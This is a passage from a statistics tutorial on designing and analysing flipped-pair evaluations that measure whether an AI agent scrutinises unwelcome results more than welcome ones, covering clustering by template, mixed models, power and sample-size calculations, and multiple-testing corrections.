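Templates of unequal size need care with any of these methods, because an average over pairs gives more weight to templates with more pairs, while an average over templates weights them equally. The two averages can differ considerably if one large template has an unusual gap. Equal weighting usually suits the question better, because the number of drugs that fit a template doesn't measure its importance.

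### Crossed designs and mixed models

So far each pair has belonged to one template. A researcher might instead write 20 scenarios and three wordings, and combine every scenario with every wording. Pairs can then be similar because they share a scenario or because they share a wording, and clustering by scenario accounts only for the first.

Suppose that half of the 0.006 came from scenarios and half from wordings. The 20 scenarios would contribute 0.003/20 to the variance of the measured gap, and the three wordings 0.003/3. The wordings alone would produce a standard error of 3.2 points, and adding scenarios would not reduce that error. Giving each scenario its own wording avoids this without increasing the number of pairs.

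If the design is already crossed, the researcher can use a two-way clustered standard error. It adds the variance clustered by scenario to the variance clustered by wording, then subtracts the variance clustered by each combination of the two, which would otherwise count twice. This standard error is unreliable with only three wordings, for the same reason that a t-test with two degrees of freedom is weak.

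A mixed model handles both kinds of grouping in one analysis. It estimates some quantities as fixed effects, here the average scrutiny gap, and treats others as random draws whose variance it estimates. For pairs within templates, the model is

score = baseline + gap × *x* + template level + template deviation × *x* + pair level + pair deviation × *x* + noise

where *x* is 1 for the unwelcome version and 0 for the welcome one. The two levels describe how often a template or pair prompts checking in general. The two deviations describe how far its gap differs from the average, with variances of 0.006 and 0.004 in the running example. (The model needs repeated runs to separate the pair deviation from noise.)

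Leaving out one of these terms can make the standard error too large or too small. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 questions from 14 subjects. A mixed model with a random level for each subject but none for each question lost most of the benefit of pairing and gave a standard error of 1.57 points for the difference between two models. Adding the question level reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from a paired test.

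The second version still assumes that the difference between two models is the same in every subject. Mandujano Reyes presents it as a generalisation of Miller's clustered formula for differences, but its subject term is the same for every model, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. A researcher who adapted this version to the 1,080 flipped pairs would get a standard error of about 1.8 points with one run, because it would ignore how the difference varies between templates. The correct figure is 2.5. The template deviation in the equation above fixes this, and Lamberti's mixed models include the equivalent term for each task.

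Mixed models can also effectively drop the template term without the researcher noticing. When the data contain little information about a variance, the software may estimate it as zero (a singular fit), and the analysis then proceeds as though there were no clustering. Mandujano Reyes encountered this in a simulation that had clustering built in, and 42 of Lamberti's 89 linear mixed models were singular. With one run per version in the running example, the estimated variance between templates would be zero in about 4% of studies with 20 templates and 28% of studies with five. An estimate of zero from five templates therefore doesn't justify ignoring clustering.

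A mixed model can handle crossed designs and unequal templates, and it estimates how much gaps vary between templates, which helps in planning later studies. Its p-values depend on more assumptions than those of the simpler tests. Lamberti found that these assumptions failed for both answer lengths and correctness, and so used the mixed models only to check the tests on task averages. The two approaches led to the same decision in 80 of 89 comparisons. For a scrutiny gap with equal numbers of pairs per template, a t-test on the template averages is usually enough, with label swapping by template as a check.

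## How many templates, pairs and runs

With 1,080 pairs from 20 templates and one run on each version, the researcher in the running example has a standard error of 2.5 points. A true gap of 5 points would reach significance only about half the time. A power calculation before the study would have shown this, and whether adding templates, pairs or runs would fix it with the fewest resources.

### From two error rates to a sample size

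Suppose for now that all pairs are independent. The researcher calls a gap significant when it passes a threshold, and two error rates limit where that threshold can be. The first, α, is the probability of a false alarm when the true average gap is zero, and is usually 0.05. The second, β, is the probability of missing a true gap of size δ, and is usually 0.20, which gives 80% power.

Measured gaps follow a roughly normal curve around the true average. A normal value lies more than 1.96 standard errors from its mean 5% of the time, counting both directions, and more than 0.84 standard errors below its mean 20% of the time. Call these two numbers *z*₁ and *z*₂. Miller derives the sample size by requiring one threshold to satisfy both error rates:

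threshold = *z*₁ × SE, counting up from a true gap of zero

threshold = δ − *z*₂ × SE, counting down from a true gap of δ

Setting the two equal gives

δ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂) × SE = 2.80 × SE

The standard error for *n* pairs with *K* runs on each version is √[(ω² + σ²/*K*)/*n*]. Here ω² is the variance of the true gaps between pairs (0.010 in the example) and σ² is the sampling noise in a difference with one run on each version (0.333). Substituting this and solving for *n* gives

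*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × (ω² + σ²/*K*) / δ²

Miller's formula has a separate noise term for each version, so it also covers designs that run one version more often than the other.

For a gap of 5 points and one run on each version, *n* is 7.85 × 0.343 / 0.0025, or about 1,078 pairs. The standard error is then 1.8 points and the threshold is 3.5 points. Raising the power to 90% would mean replacing 0.84 with 1.28, and would require about 1,440 pairs.

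The researcher can also fix *n* and solve for δ, which gives the minimum detectable gap:

minimum detectable gap = 2.80 × SE

For the 400 pairs in the first calculation, with a standard error of 2.9 points, the true gap needed for 80% power is 8.2 points. This is larger than the 5.7 points that a measured gap needs for significance, because a true gap of 5.7 points would produce a measured gap below 5.7 half the time. People often confuse the two figures, and *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) warns against treating one as the other. Wang's HumanEval comparisons, with both pairing and averaging, need a measured difference of 2 to 4 points for significance but a true difference of about 3 to 6 points for 80% power.

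The value of 2.80 applies to a single test. Correcting for many tests raises it. For the 78 comparisons in *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), it rises to 4.26 at the strictest step of the correction.

### One run or many

More runs on each version reduce the number of pairs the researcher needs, but increase the total number of runs.

| Runs on each version | Pairs | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
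| 1 | 1,078 | 2,156 |
| 2 | 555 | 2,220 |
| 5 | 241 | 2,410 |
| 20 | 84 | 3,360 |
| No limit | 32 | No limit |

The study can never have fewer than 32 pairs, because even endless runs leave the variance of 0.010 between pairs.

The total rises because sampling noise depends only on the total number of runs, while the error from variation between pairs shrinks only with new pairs. Running 1,000 pairs once gives the same sampling noise in the measured gap as running 100 pairs ten times. If pairs took no effort to write, it would always be better to use a run on a new pair than on an old one. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) proves a similar result for model graders, with an exception for noise that enters an estimate as a square. Repetition reduces that noise, so the exception would apply to the test for effects that cancel, which uses squared gaps.

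There is still a good case for two runs per item. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that researchers cannot calculate a design's noise from one run per item. Running each item a second time adds only 64 runs to the total here and lets the researcher measure the instability floor on the actual test cases.

Pairs are rarely free, since someone has to write them and check that only the outcome differs. Suppose each pair costs as much as *c* runs. The cost of the study is *n*(*c* + 2*K*), and *n* is proportional to ω² + σ²/*K*. Multiplying these gives

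cost ∝ *c*ω² + 2σ² + 2ω²*K* + *c*σ²/*K*

Only the last two terms depend on *K*. One grows with *K* and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

best *K* = √[*c*σ² / (2ω²)]

If a pair takes as much of the budget as ten runs, the best *K* is √(10 × 0.333 / 0.020), or about 13. The study then needs 112 pairs and a total budget equivalent to 4,032 runs. With one run on each version, the total would be 12,936. The exact *K* matters little near the optimum, since the total would be 4,820 with five runs on each version and 4,200 with twenty.

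These calculations give every pair the same number of runs, which wastes runs on decisions that never vary. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) divide a fixed number of outputs between new tasks and repeats, and use disagreements between runs to bound the error. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, their intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling with the same 1,100 outputs in 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

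A researcher can also run out of pairs. Messing studied this on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, where differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. The best plan added questions until none remained and then used the rest of the budget for new prompt wordings, which roughly halved the error. A plan that only added questions brought no further improvement once none were left.

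### Templates set a minimum

When pairs share templates, the variance of the measured gap has three parts. With *T* templates, *m* pairs from each and *K* runs on each version, it is

variance = 0.006/*T* + 0.004/(*Tm*) + (1/3)/(*TmK*)

To detect a 5-point gap with 80% power, the researcher has to reduce the variance of the estimated gap to (0.05/2.80)², or 0.000319. The first part of that variance depends only on the number of templates. With 18 templates it is already 0.000333, so no number of pairs or runs is enough. With 20 it is 0.000300, which leaves only 0.000019 for the other two parts.

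| Templates | Pairs from each, one run | Total pairs | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 or fewer | Impossible | | |
| 20 | 911 | 18,220 | 36,440 |
| 40 | 51 | 2,040 | 4,080 |
| 100 | 14 | 1,400 | 2,800 |

Going from 20 templates to 40 therefore saves about 32,000 runs. Adding runs to each pair does not make up for having fewer templates. With 20 runs on each version, 20 templates would need 56 pairs per template, or 44,800 runs in total.

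These figures use the normal curve, so they understate what the t-test on template averages requires. With 20 templates, the t-test falls just short of 80% power no matter how many pairs there are, so the minimum becomes 21. With 40 templates, each needs about 56 pairs instead of 51, and with 100 templates, each still needs 14.

The best compromise again depends on costs. Suppose a program fills in the pairs for free, but writing a template costs as much as 100 runs. By the normal approximation, the cheapest design has about 39 templates with 53 pairs each, and costs as much as about 8,000 runs. A design with 100 templates would cost as much as 12,800 runs, and one with 20 templates as much as 38,440.

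Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of concentrating a test on few templates, using GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each school mathematics problem. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and scored a small model on each draw. The standard deviation of the scores was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. Templates matter more there than in the running example because Qiu measured scores, not paired differences. About three quarters of the variance in success rates lay between templates, so going from five variants per template to ten lowered the standard deviation by only about 2%.

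Qiu also shows that the formula has to match the sampling plan. If the templates come from a limited pool and the conclusion covers only that pool, the researcher should multiply the template part by the share of the pool left untested. For 20 templates from a pool of 50, this multiplies 0.006/20 by 0.6, and the number of pairs per template falls from 911 to 122. If the study tests the whole pool, the template part is zero. Without these corrections, Qiu's predictions were off by 13% to 35%.

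### Checking the figure with discordant pairs

For a yes-or-no measure with one run on each version, a formula made for the McNemar test offers a check on the 1,078 pairs. The version that *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator* prints comes from a 1987 paper by Connor:

*n* = [*z*₁√*d* + *z*₂√(*d* − δ²)]² / δ²

where *d* is the expected share of discordant pairs. With *d* at 0.345 and δ at 0.05, it gives about 1,080. The two formulas agree because *d* − δ² is the variance of a difference that can only be 1, 0 or −1.

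The exact test needs slightly more, roughly 1,120 pairs, because its p-values can take only certain values. Its power also depends on how many pairs turn out to be discordant. SAS's *The POWER Procedure*, the manual for a statistics package, describes averaging the power over every possible number of discordant pairs, weighted by the probability of each number.

Since *n* is almost proportional to *d*, the number of pairs needed to detect a 5-point gap depends on how often decisions change for other reasons. It takes about 310 pairs if 10% are discordant and about 1,880 if 60% are. The most favourable case is when no pair changes in the opposite direction, which *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) considers for methods meant to make AI agents more reliable. If a method truly fixed 5% of tasks and broke none, detecting it with 80% power would take 157 tasks. With the 60 tasks in that study,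 the exact test would detect it 7.9% of the time, because significance takes at least six changes and the method would fix three tasks on average.

Because the minimum detectable difference depends on how often two methods disagree, a smaller gain can be better evidence than a larger one. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* compares ways of answering questions about videos. In one comparison on 200 questions, two methods of selecting frames disagreed on 35, so the minimum detectable difference was 2.80 × √(0.175/200), or 8.3 points. In other comparisons, the methods disagreed on only 2.5% to 7.5% of the same questions, which lowers the minimum to between 3.1 and 5.4 points. A gain of 3.0 points in one of those comparisons is better evidence than a gain of 3.5 points from selecting frames.

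Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) made this calculation for *Qistas* before collecting any data. Qistas is a protocol for testing whether models treat Iraq's regional and religious groups alike. One part checks whether a model refuses a request about one group more often than the same request about another. The original plan had 30 pairs. If 30% of them were discordant, there would be nine discordant pairs, and the exact test would have 80% power only if about 91% of those went the same way. The researchers therefore increased the number to 50 pairs. At the same rate, 15 would be discordant, and 84% of those would need to go the same way.

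The test can still reliably detect only large differences. If 30% of pairs are discordant and they split 84 to 16, the gap is about 20 percentage points. In the running example, the discordant pairs split 57 to 43. Alseelawi and Aljumaily acknowledge this limit, describing the test as a detector of strong asymmetries, and they will report results for single topics without testing them.

### What pairing saves

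Sociologists faced the same planning problem in hiring audits. In a matched audit, two applicants who differ in one respect, such as a criminal record, apply to the same employer. The employer corresponds to a flipped pair's shared case, and the McNemar test applies in the same way. Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson published power calculations for these audits in 2016 and cautioned that power depends on how often employers treat both applicants alike, which is hard to know in advance.

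*To Match or Not to Match?* (2018), by the same three authors, compares matched audits with audits that send each employer a single applicant. The unmatched design needs a smaller sample if fewer than half of the employers give both applicants the same answer. Even agreement above half may not be enough for matching to help. If an agent reruns 10% of reports on each side, its decisions on two unrelated reports agree 82% of the time, so pairing helps only if its decisions on two versions of the same report agree more often than that.

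In the running example, the rates are near 50%, so unrelated reports would agree about half the time. The two versions agree more often than that, in 65.5% of pairs, so the researcher needs 1,078 pairs instead of about 1,570 unrelated reports on each side.

Small gaps are often hard to detect in this field. In one audit, matched pairs of young men applied for 300 entry-level jobs, and one man in each pair reported an arrest that had not led to a conviction. The callback rate for the men who reported an arrest was about 4 percentage points lower. Even if only 10% of employers had responded differently to the two men, 300 pairs would give 80% power only to detect gaps of about 5 points or more.

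Pairing saves much more when each score is an average of many runs. *OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models 84 programming tasks inside the Roblox game engine, with 16 attempts at each. For a typical pair of models, the minimum detectable difference in success rate was 9.2 points with a paired analysis (ranging from 6.2 to 11.7, depending on the models) and 18.3 without. An unpaired analysis would need about four times as many tasks to match the paired one. Before correction for multiple tests, the paired analysis found a significant difference in 34 of the 78 pairs of models, although every model's confidence interval overlapped with every other model's.

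The best five models were within 1.1 points of one another. Detecting a difference that small would take about 5,900 tasks of the same kind. Running more attempts per task would not make up for having too few tasks. The variance of a single attempt cannot exceed 0.25, so with 16 attempts per task, sampling noise accounts for at most about a third of the variance behind the 9.2-point detectable difference. Unlimited attempts could lower that difference only to about 7.4 points, because the rest of the variance comes from models being good at different tasks. With 84 pairs and 20 runs, the running example can detect a difference of 5 points, because one agent's results on two versions of a report are more alike than two models' results on the same task.

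The 84 OpenGameEval tasks use only 11 game worlds, which could have made the figures too optimistic if tasks in the same world had similar success rates. Turkel and colleagues found that success rates were no more alike within a world than between worlds. Clustering by world raised the standard errors by an average of 6%.

### Smaller gaps and comparisons between models

The required number of pairs and the minimum number of templates are both inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples them.

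| True gap | Pairs, 1 run | Pairs, 20 runs | Minimum templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 270 | 21 | 5 |
| 5 points | 1,078 | 84 | 19 |
| 2.5 points | 4,312 | 335 | 76 |
| 1.25 points | 17,247 | 1,340 | 302 |

The two middle columns assume independent pairs. The last column uses the normal approximation, and using a t-test instead would add two templates to each row. The table also assumes that the true gaps vary as much around a small average as around a large one. If they vary less around a small average, the last two columns are too pessimistic.

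A study can therefore have enough pairs to detect one effect but far too few to detect another. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested models that stand in for survey respondents, swapping one characteristic of the imagined person at a time. With 100 pairs, it could detect an average difference as small as 0.28 standard deviations. Swapping education produced a difference of 0.59, but swapping gender produced one of only 0.12, which would take about 545 pairs to detect.

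Comparing the gaps of two models takes more runs than measuring either one. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new version of the agent has a smaller scrutiny gap than the old one. Each gap has its own sampling noise, so the variance of the difference between them is about twice that of a single gap. To detect a 5-point difference between the gaps, the researcher needs to run both agents on about 2,156 pairs, which takes 8,624 runs, four times as many as for one gap.

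The difference between two gaps is often smaller than the gaps themselves. If an update cuts the gap from 5 points to 2.5, detecting that 2.5-point difference takes about 34,500 runs, 16 times the original requirement. Using the same pairs for both agents helps if the same reports produce large gaps in both, but it cannot remove sampling noise. With one run on each version, even identical true gaps would lower the requirement only from 2,156 pairs to 2,094. With 20 runs on each version, they would lower it from 168 pairs to 105.

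The number of templates is a separate limit here too. If the two agents' template gaps are unrelated, the minimum number of templates for a 5-point difference doubles to 38.

### Estimating the inputs from a pilot

The formulas need the variances in advance. A pilot can supply them if it has several templates, at least two pairs from each and at least two runs on each version. The researcher then works upwards:

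1. The variance between runs of the same version, averaged over pairs and added up over the two versions, estimates the sampling noise.
2. The variance between the average differences of pairs from the same template, minus the noise left in those averages, estimates the variance between pairs (0.004 in the example).
3. The variance between template averages, minus what pairs and runs contribute to it, estimates the variance between templates (0.006).

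Miller advises drawing whole groups when estimating from a subset of the data, so that the pilot can be used to measure how similar pairs from the same template are. Lamberti's pilot could not be used to measure similarity between repetitions of a task, because each of its seven models ran six tasks only once in each format.

Small pilots give poor estimates even when the design is right. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a recommendation of at least 20 pilot runs for estimating a variance, and adds a margin for the remaining uncertainty. The margin should be generous, because the standard error of a variance estimated from 20 normally distributed values is about a third of the variance, and that error carries over to the required sample size. A pilot of 50 flipped pairs with one run each would put the discordant share between about 21% and 48%, which corresponds to a required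 sample of 670 to 1,500 pairs.

The variance between templates determines the minimum number of templates, but it is also the hardest variance to estimate. Suppose a pilot has 20 templates, five pairs from each and five runs on each version, for a total of 1,000 runs. If the true variance between templates is 0.006, the pilot's estimate has a standard error of about 0.0065, and about one such pilot in five would give an estimate of zero or below. A researcher who accepted that estimate would conclude that a few templates are enough. Twenty runs on each version would halve the standard error but bring the pilot to 4,000 runs, more than the full study with 100 templates.

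Qiu tested how well pilots predict the effect of concentrating problems on few templates. Pilots with six source questions gave predictions between 38% too low and 20% too high, while pilots with 15 were between 11% too low and 16% too high. Qiu recommends at least 15 source questions, and notes that Eldridge and colleagues found that pilots for medical trials are usually too small for the same purpose. Qiu's pilot also used more model calls than one full evaluation (2,560 against 1,600), so it is worthwhile only if many evaluations reuse the result.

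Earlier results on the same material can provide variance estimates with less effort. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu found that public results from three earlier systems predicted the spread for a typical new system almost as well as results from ten. The spread still varied considerably between systems, so a researcher who borrows variances from another model should recalculate them once the new results are available.

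Using many templates also reduces the effect of underestimating the variance between templates. Suppose the true variance is 0.012, twice what the researcher assumed. With 100 templates, the number of pairs needed per template rises from 14 to 17, but with 40 templates it rises from 51 to 456.

A researcher should set δ to the smallest gap that would matter to the people who rely on the agent, rather than to the gap measured in a pilot. In a pilot of 50 pairs with one run, the standard error is 8.3 points, so a measured gap has to exceed 16 points to be significant. A researcher who goes ahead only if the pilot is significant, and uses its measured gap as δ, would plan for a gap of at least 16 points and might use only 103 pairs. If the true gap is 5 points, that study would have about 14% power.

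### When to simulate

The formulas assume a simple average, equal templates and a normal curve. When the planned analysis departs from these, the researcher can estimate its power by simulating the whole study:

1. Draw a gap for each template around the average of 5 points, then a gap for each pair around its template's gap.
2. Draw a general rerun probability for each pair, and place the two versions half a gap above and below it.
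3. Generate the runs, and analyse them with exactly the test planned for the real data.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and count the share of significant results.

With 2,000 repetitions, an estimated power of 80% has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. The researcher should also repeat the exercise with an average gap of zero, since a test that gives false alarms 12% of the time will appear to have excellent power.

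Simulation is worth the effort when there are fewer than about 30 templates, when templates vary greatly in size, when a few long sessions dominate the counts, or when the analysis uses a mixed model. It also requires the researcher to spell out assumptions that are implicit in a formula. For example, if a report has a rerun probability of 2%, a gap of 10 points centred on that figure would extend below 0%, so the researcher has to decide how gaps shrink near 0% and 100%.

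Software can do these calculations, but its defaults may not suit flipped pairs. The power formula in *evalci*, a Python library for comparing models (Chandrahas, 2026), is for two separate groups. It doesn't account for pairing, so for the running example it would give about 1,570 reports on each side. The library's simulation option lets the user set the share of items whose difficulty affects both sides. Chandrahas describes that setting as a simplification and its results as indicative.

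### Power calculated after the study

Researchers with a non-significant result sometimes calculate power afterwards, treating the gap they measured as the true one. This "observed power" adds no information, because it depends only on the p-value. If the measured gap is *z* standard errors from zero, observed power is the probability that a normal value centred on *z* exceeds 1.96, and *z* already determines the p-value.

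| p-value | Observed power |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 73% |
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.09 | 40% |
| 0.30 | 18% |

Every non-significant result has an observed power below about 50%, whatever the size of the study. A study of 100,000 pairs that measured a gap of almost zero would have an observed power of about 5%, even though it had an excellent chance of detecting any gap that matters. Low observed power therefore doesn't show that a study was too small, and it isn't a reason to discount a non-significant result.

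The 400 pairs in the running example have 40% power, but that figure depends on the true gap, which the example sets at 5 points. If the same study had measured a gap of 2 points, its observed power would have been about 10%, but its real power would still have been 40%.

Comparing the measured gap with the minimum detectable gap after the study has the same flaw. Their ratio is *z*/2.80, so the comparison restates the p-value, as Lamberti notes. It can also be misleading, because a measured gap of 7 points from 400 pairs is significant even though it is below the minimum detectable gap of 8.2. The minimum detectable gap is still worth publishing as a description of the design, since it depends on the standard error and not on the measured gap. The confidence interval shows which gaps remain plausible once the data are in.

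## Testing many measures of scrutiny

The sample sizes so far are for one test of one measure. The researcher in the running example scores twelve measures on every response, and each one adds another chance of a false positive. If the agent is even-handed on all twelve and the measures are independent, the probability of finding at least one significant gap at the 0.05 level is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

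Scrutiny measures usually overlap, since an agent that reruns an analysis also runs more commands. Overlap lowers the risk because false alarms then tend to occur together. If every pair of measures has a correlation of 0.5, the 46% falls to about 32%, and at 0.9 it falls to about 13%, still well above 5%.

### Two error rates

The family-wise error rate is the probability that a set of tests produces at least one false alarm. The false discovery rate is the average share of significant results that are false alarms, counting the share as zero when nothing is significant. If a study reports 20 gaps and one is false, the whole study counts as a failure under the family-wise criterion, even though only 5% of the reported gaps are false.

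The family-wise rate suits a researcher who will assert each gap as a finding. A researcher who is screening measures to decide which deserve a larger study can use the false discovery rate, since one wasted follow-up in twenty does little harm. Hemerik (2026) points out in *Multiple Testing* that this is a weaker guarantee, because it limits the average share of false discoveries over many studies, and the share in any single study can be much higher. If no measure has a true gap, every discovery is false and the two rates are equal.

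### Three corrections on one list

Suppose the researcher tests 1,100 pairs, which we treat as unrelated for now. The 5-point gap in reruns gives a p-value of 0.0047. The other eleven p-values in the table are invented.

| Measure | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Significant under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises an objection to the method | 0.001 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 | All three |
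| Number of commands run | 0.003 | 0.0045 | 0.0083 | All three |
| Reruns the analysis | 0.0047 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 | Holm, Benjamini-Hochberg |
| Opens the raw data | 0.018 | 0.0056 | 0.0167 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| Questions the sample size | 0.020 | 0.0063 | 0.0208 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| Looks for contrary studies | 0.034 | 0.0071 | 0.0250 | None |
| Words spent on the method | 0.046 | 0.0083 | 0.0292 | None |
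| Asks for missing details | 0.11 | 0.0100 | 0.0333 | None |
| Checks the units | 0.24 | 0.0125 | 0.0375 | None |
| Recalculates a percentage | 0.41 | 0.0167 | 0.0417 | None |
| Tries a second statistical method | 0.63 | 0.0250 | 0.0458 | None |
| Checks the references | 0.88 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | None |

Without correction, seven measures are significant.

The Bonferroni method divides 0.05 by the number of tests and uses the result, 0.0042, as the significance threshold for every measure. Two measures pass. The method controls the family-wise error rate regardless of how the measures are related, because the probability of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the separate false-alarm probabilities.

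Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next smallest with 0.05/11, then 0.05/10, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is not below its threshold. Here three measures pass, including the rerun measure. Holm gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni. If *N* of the measures have no gap, the chance that any of those *N* has a p-value below 0.05/*N* is at most 5%. If none does, Holm cannot raise a false alarm. It can pass at most 12 − *N* measures with real gaps before it reaches one without a gap, and the threshold at that point is at most 0.05/*N*. Holm finds every gap that Bonferroni finds, so the main reason to prefer Bonferroni is its simple matching confidence intervals.

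The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate. It compares the *i*-th smallest p-value with *i* × 0.05/12, finds the largest *i* whose p-value is at or below this threshold, and counts that measure and all those with smaller p-values as significant. Five measures are significant. The fourth measure's p-value exceeds its own threshold (0.018 against 0.0167), but the measure is included because the fifth meets its threshold.

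Benjamini-Hochberg requires the measures to be independent or to have a form of positive dependence. Hemerik notes that it often works in practice even when this condition isn't met, especially with two-sided p-values. A variant by Benjamini and Yekutieli works under any dependence but divides each threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/12, or about 3.1. On this list it would accept only the first measure, which is fewer than Bonferroni accepts.

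With Benjamini-Hochberg, adding measures that give strong results can also make weaker results significant. If the researcher added twelve measures that were certain to differ, such as whether the response mentions harm, the p-value of 0.034 would rank 18th of 24. Its threshold would rise to 0.0375, making it significant even though the p-value itself had not changed. The researcher therefore has to fix the set of measures before collecting the data.

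Correcting for multiple tests requires a larger sample. The Bonferroni correction raises the 1.96 in the sample-size formula to 2.87, so detecting a 5-point gap with 80% power takes 1,887 pairs instead of 1,078. The minimum number of templates rises from 19 to 33. A researcher who stays with 1,078 pairs has a 47% chance of detecting the gap in reruns.

### Swapping labels across all measures at once

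Bonferroni and Holm allow for the worst possible relationship between measures. Peter Westfall and Stanley Young's method instead uses the relationship in the data. For flipped pairs, it extends the label swapping used for one measure:

1. Pick a random set of pairs and swap their "unwelcome" and "welcome" labels, which reverses the sign of all twelve differences in each of those pairs.
2. Calculate *t* for every measure and keep only the largest, ignoring signs.
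3. Repeat this thousands of times. The value that the largest *t* exceeds in 5% of repetitions is the threshold.
4. Accept every measure whose real *t* passes. Then remove those measures and repeat with the rest, which may lower the threshold.

Each swap applies to all the measures at once, so the swapped data keep the correlations between measures. When two measures are nearly duplicates, including the second barely increases the largest *t* and so barely raises the threshold. The table gives the first threshold and the number of pairs needed to detect a 5-point gap, assuming the same correlation between any two measures.

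| Correlation between measures | Threshold for *t* | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.86 | 1,880 |
| 0.5 | 2.77 | 1,790 |
| 0.9 | 2.41 | 1,450 |

Joint permutation needs only slightly fewer pairs than Bonferroni's 1,887 unless the measures overlap heavily. Its advantage can be larger with few observations. Hemerik tests ten characteristics of five cars for a link with fuel economy at the 0.10 level. Five cars have only 120 orderings, so no p-value can fall much below 1/60, and none is significant after Bonferroni multiplies it by ten. Joint permutation detects two links. On a much larger dataset, it detects 74 effects, compared with 53 for Holm.

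Joint swapping assumes that the swaps leave the distribution of the data unchanged when no measure has an effect (*Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence*, 2011). Swapping each pair separately meets this condition under the sharp null, but not under the average null, where pairs from the same template share that template's gap. A researcher who wants to generalise beyond the tested templates therefore has to swap all of a template's pairs together, as with a single measure. Otherwise the threshold will be too low.

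Ignoring templates raises the chance of a false alarm more with many measures than with one. A researcher might test all twelve measures on the 1,080 pairs from 20 templates, with one run on each version. If the measures were independent, had no average gap, and varied between templates as much as reruns do, applying Bonferroni to ordinary standard errors would give a 38% chance of at least one false alarm instead of 5%.

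Joint swapping by template also needs only six templates to reach 0.05, the same as a test of one measure, whereas separate swapping tests with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0042 need at least nine. Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf's version resamples the data instead of swapping labels, so here it would draw whole templates with replacement. This version is only approximately valid in finite samples.

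### One measure, a fixed order or an index

The researcher can also avoid much of the correction by testing fewer hypotheses. Drug regulators have long dealt with this problem, because most trials record several outcomes. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) covers the main options.

The simplest approach is to name one primary measure in advance and test it at 0.05. The other eleven are then used only to suggest hypotheses for later studies. Reruns are a good primary measure because they need no grader. But an agent may show a directional difference that the primary measure misses.

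Testing the measures in a fixed order allows more claims. The researcher ranks them in advance and tests each at 0.05, stopping at the first that fails to reach significance. This controls the family-wise error rate because a false alarm requires the first measure with no true gap to reach significance, which happens at most 5% of the time. The result depends heavily on the order. For the list above, the best order would make seven measures significant, while starting with requests for missing details would make none significant.

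The researcher can combine the two ideas by testing reruns first at 0.05 and, only if that test succeeds, applying Holm to the other eleven measures. On the list, this accepts the same three measures as Holm alone, but the test of reruns needs 1,078 pairs instead of 1,887.

A stricter option is to require a gap on every measure. The FDA calls measures used this way co-primary endpoints. This requirement lowers the risk of a false claim but raises the risk of missing a real effect. With 80% power on each of twelve independent measures, the chance that all twelve show a gap is 7%.

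The last option is to combine the measures into an index. The researcher divides each measure's difference by its standard deviation, averages the twelve results within each pair, and runs one test. The FDA describes a similar endpoint for pancreatic cell transplants. A patient counts as a responder only if they have normal blood sugar control and no further episodes of low blood sugar.

An index works very well when the measures all shift in the same direction. If the differences on any two measures have a correlation of 0.3, the index needs about 390 pairs when all twelve measures have the same gap as reruns, relative to their standard deviations. It needs about 1,550 when only six have that gap, and about 55,600 when only reruns do, because the other eleven measures dilute the average.

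The harder case is an agent that reruns more analyses when results are unwelcome but opens the raw data less often, by the same standardised amount. The two gaps cancel in the index, so its test has only a 5% chance of reaching significance, however many pairs there are. Testing the measures separately, with 1,078 pairs and a Bonferroni threshold for twelve tests, gives about a 72% chance of detecting at least one of the two gaps.

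An index of zero is correct here if the two checks catch the same errors, because the agent puts equal effort into both versions. It is misleading if reruns catch faulty calculations and the raw data reveal fabricated patients, because the agent will then miss different errors in welcome and unwelcome reports, and so is not even-handed. FDA notes that a single test of a combined outcome has no multiplicity problem, but advises care over the effects on its components. A researcher who uses an index should therefore publish each measure's gap beside it and run a second test, joint label swapping, which tests the largest gap in either direction. The researcher can split the 0.05 between the two tests, for instance 0.04 for the index and 0.01 for label swapping.

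An index also requires deciding in advance which direction counts as more scrutiny. The direction is obvious for reruns but less so for the number of words about the method, because a long passage may contain praise.

### What counts as the family

All these corrections depend on which tests are grouped together. *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) and *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) argue that researchers often correct when they don't need to. A claim about one measure has a 5% false-alarm rate however many other measures the researcher tests. Correction is needed for a joint claim that a gap exists on at least one of several measures. With three independent measures, the false-alarm rate for the joint claim is 14.3%, and testing each measure at 0.017 brings it back to 5%.

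The logic is sound, but most conclusions about scrutiny are joint claims. A researcher who finds a gap in reruns and concludes that the agent checks unwelcome results more thoroughly would have drawn the same conclusion from a gap in objections or commands, so all twelve tests belong to one family. A company that wants to forecast its computing bill cares only about reruns and needs no correction for the other measures.

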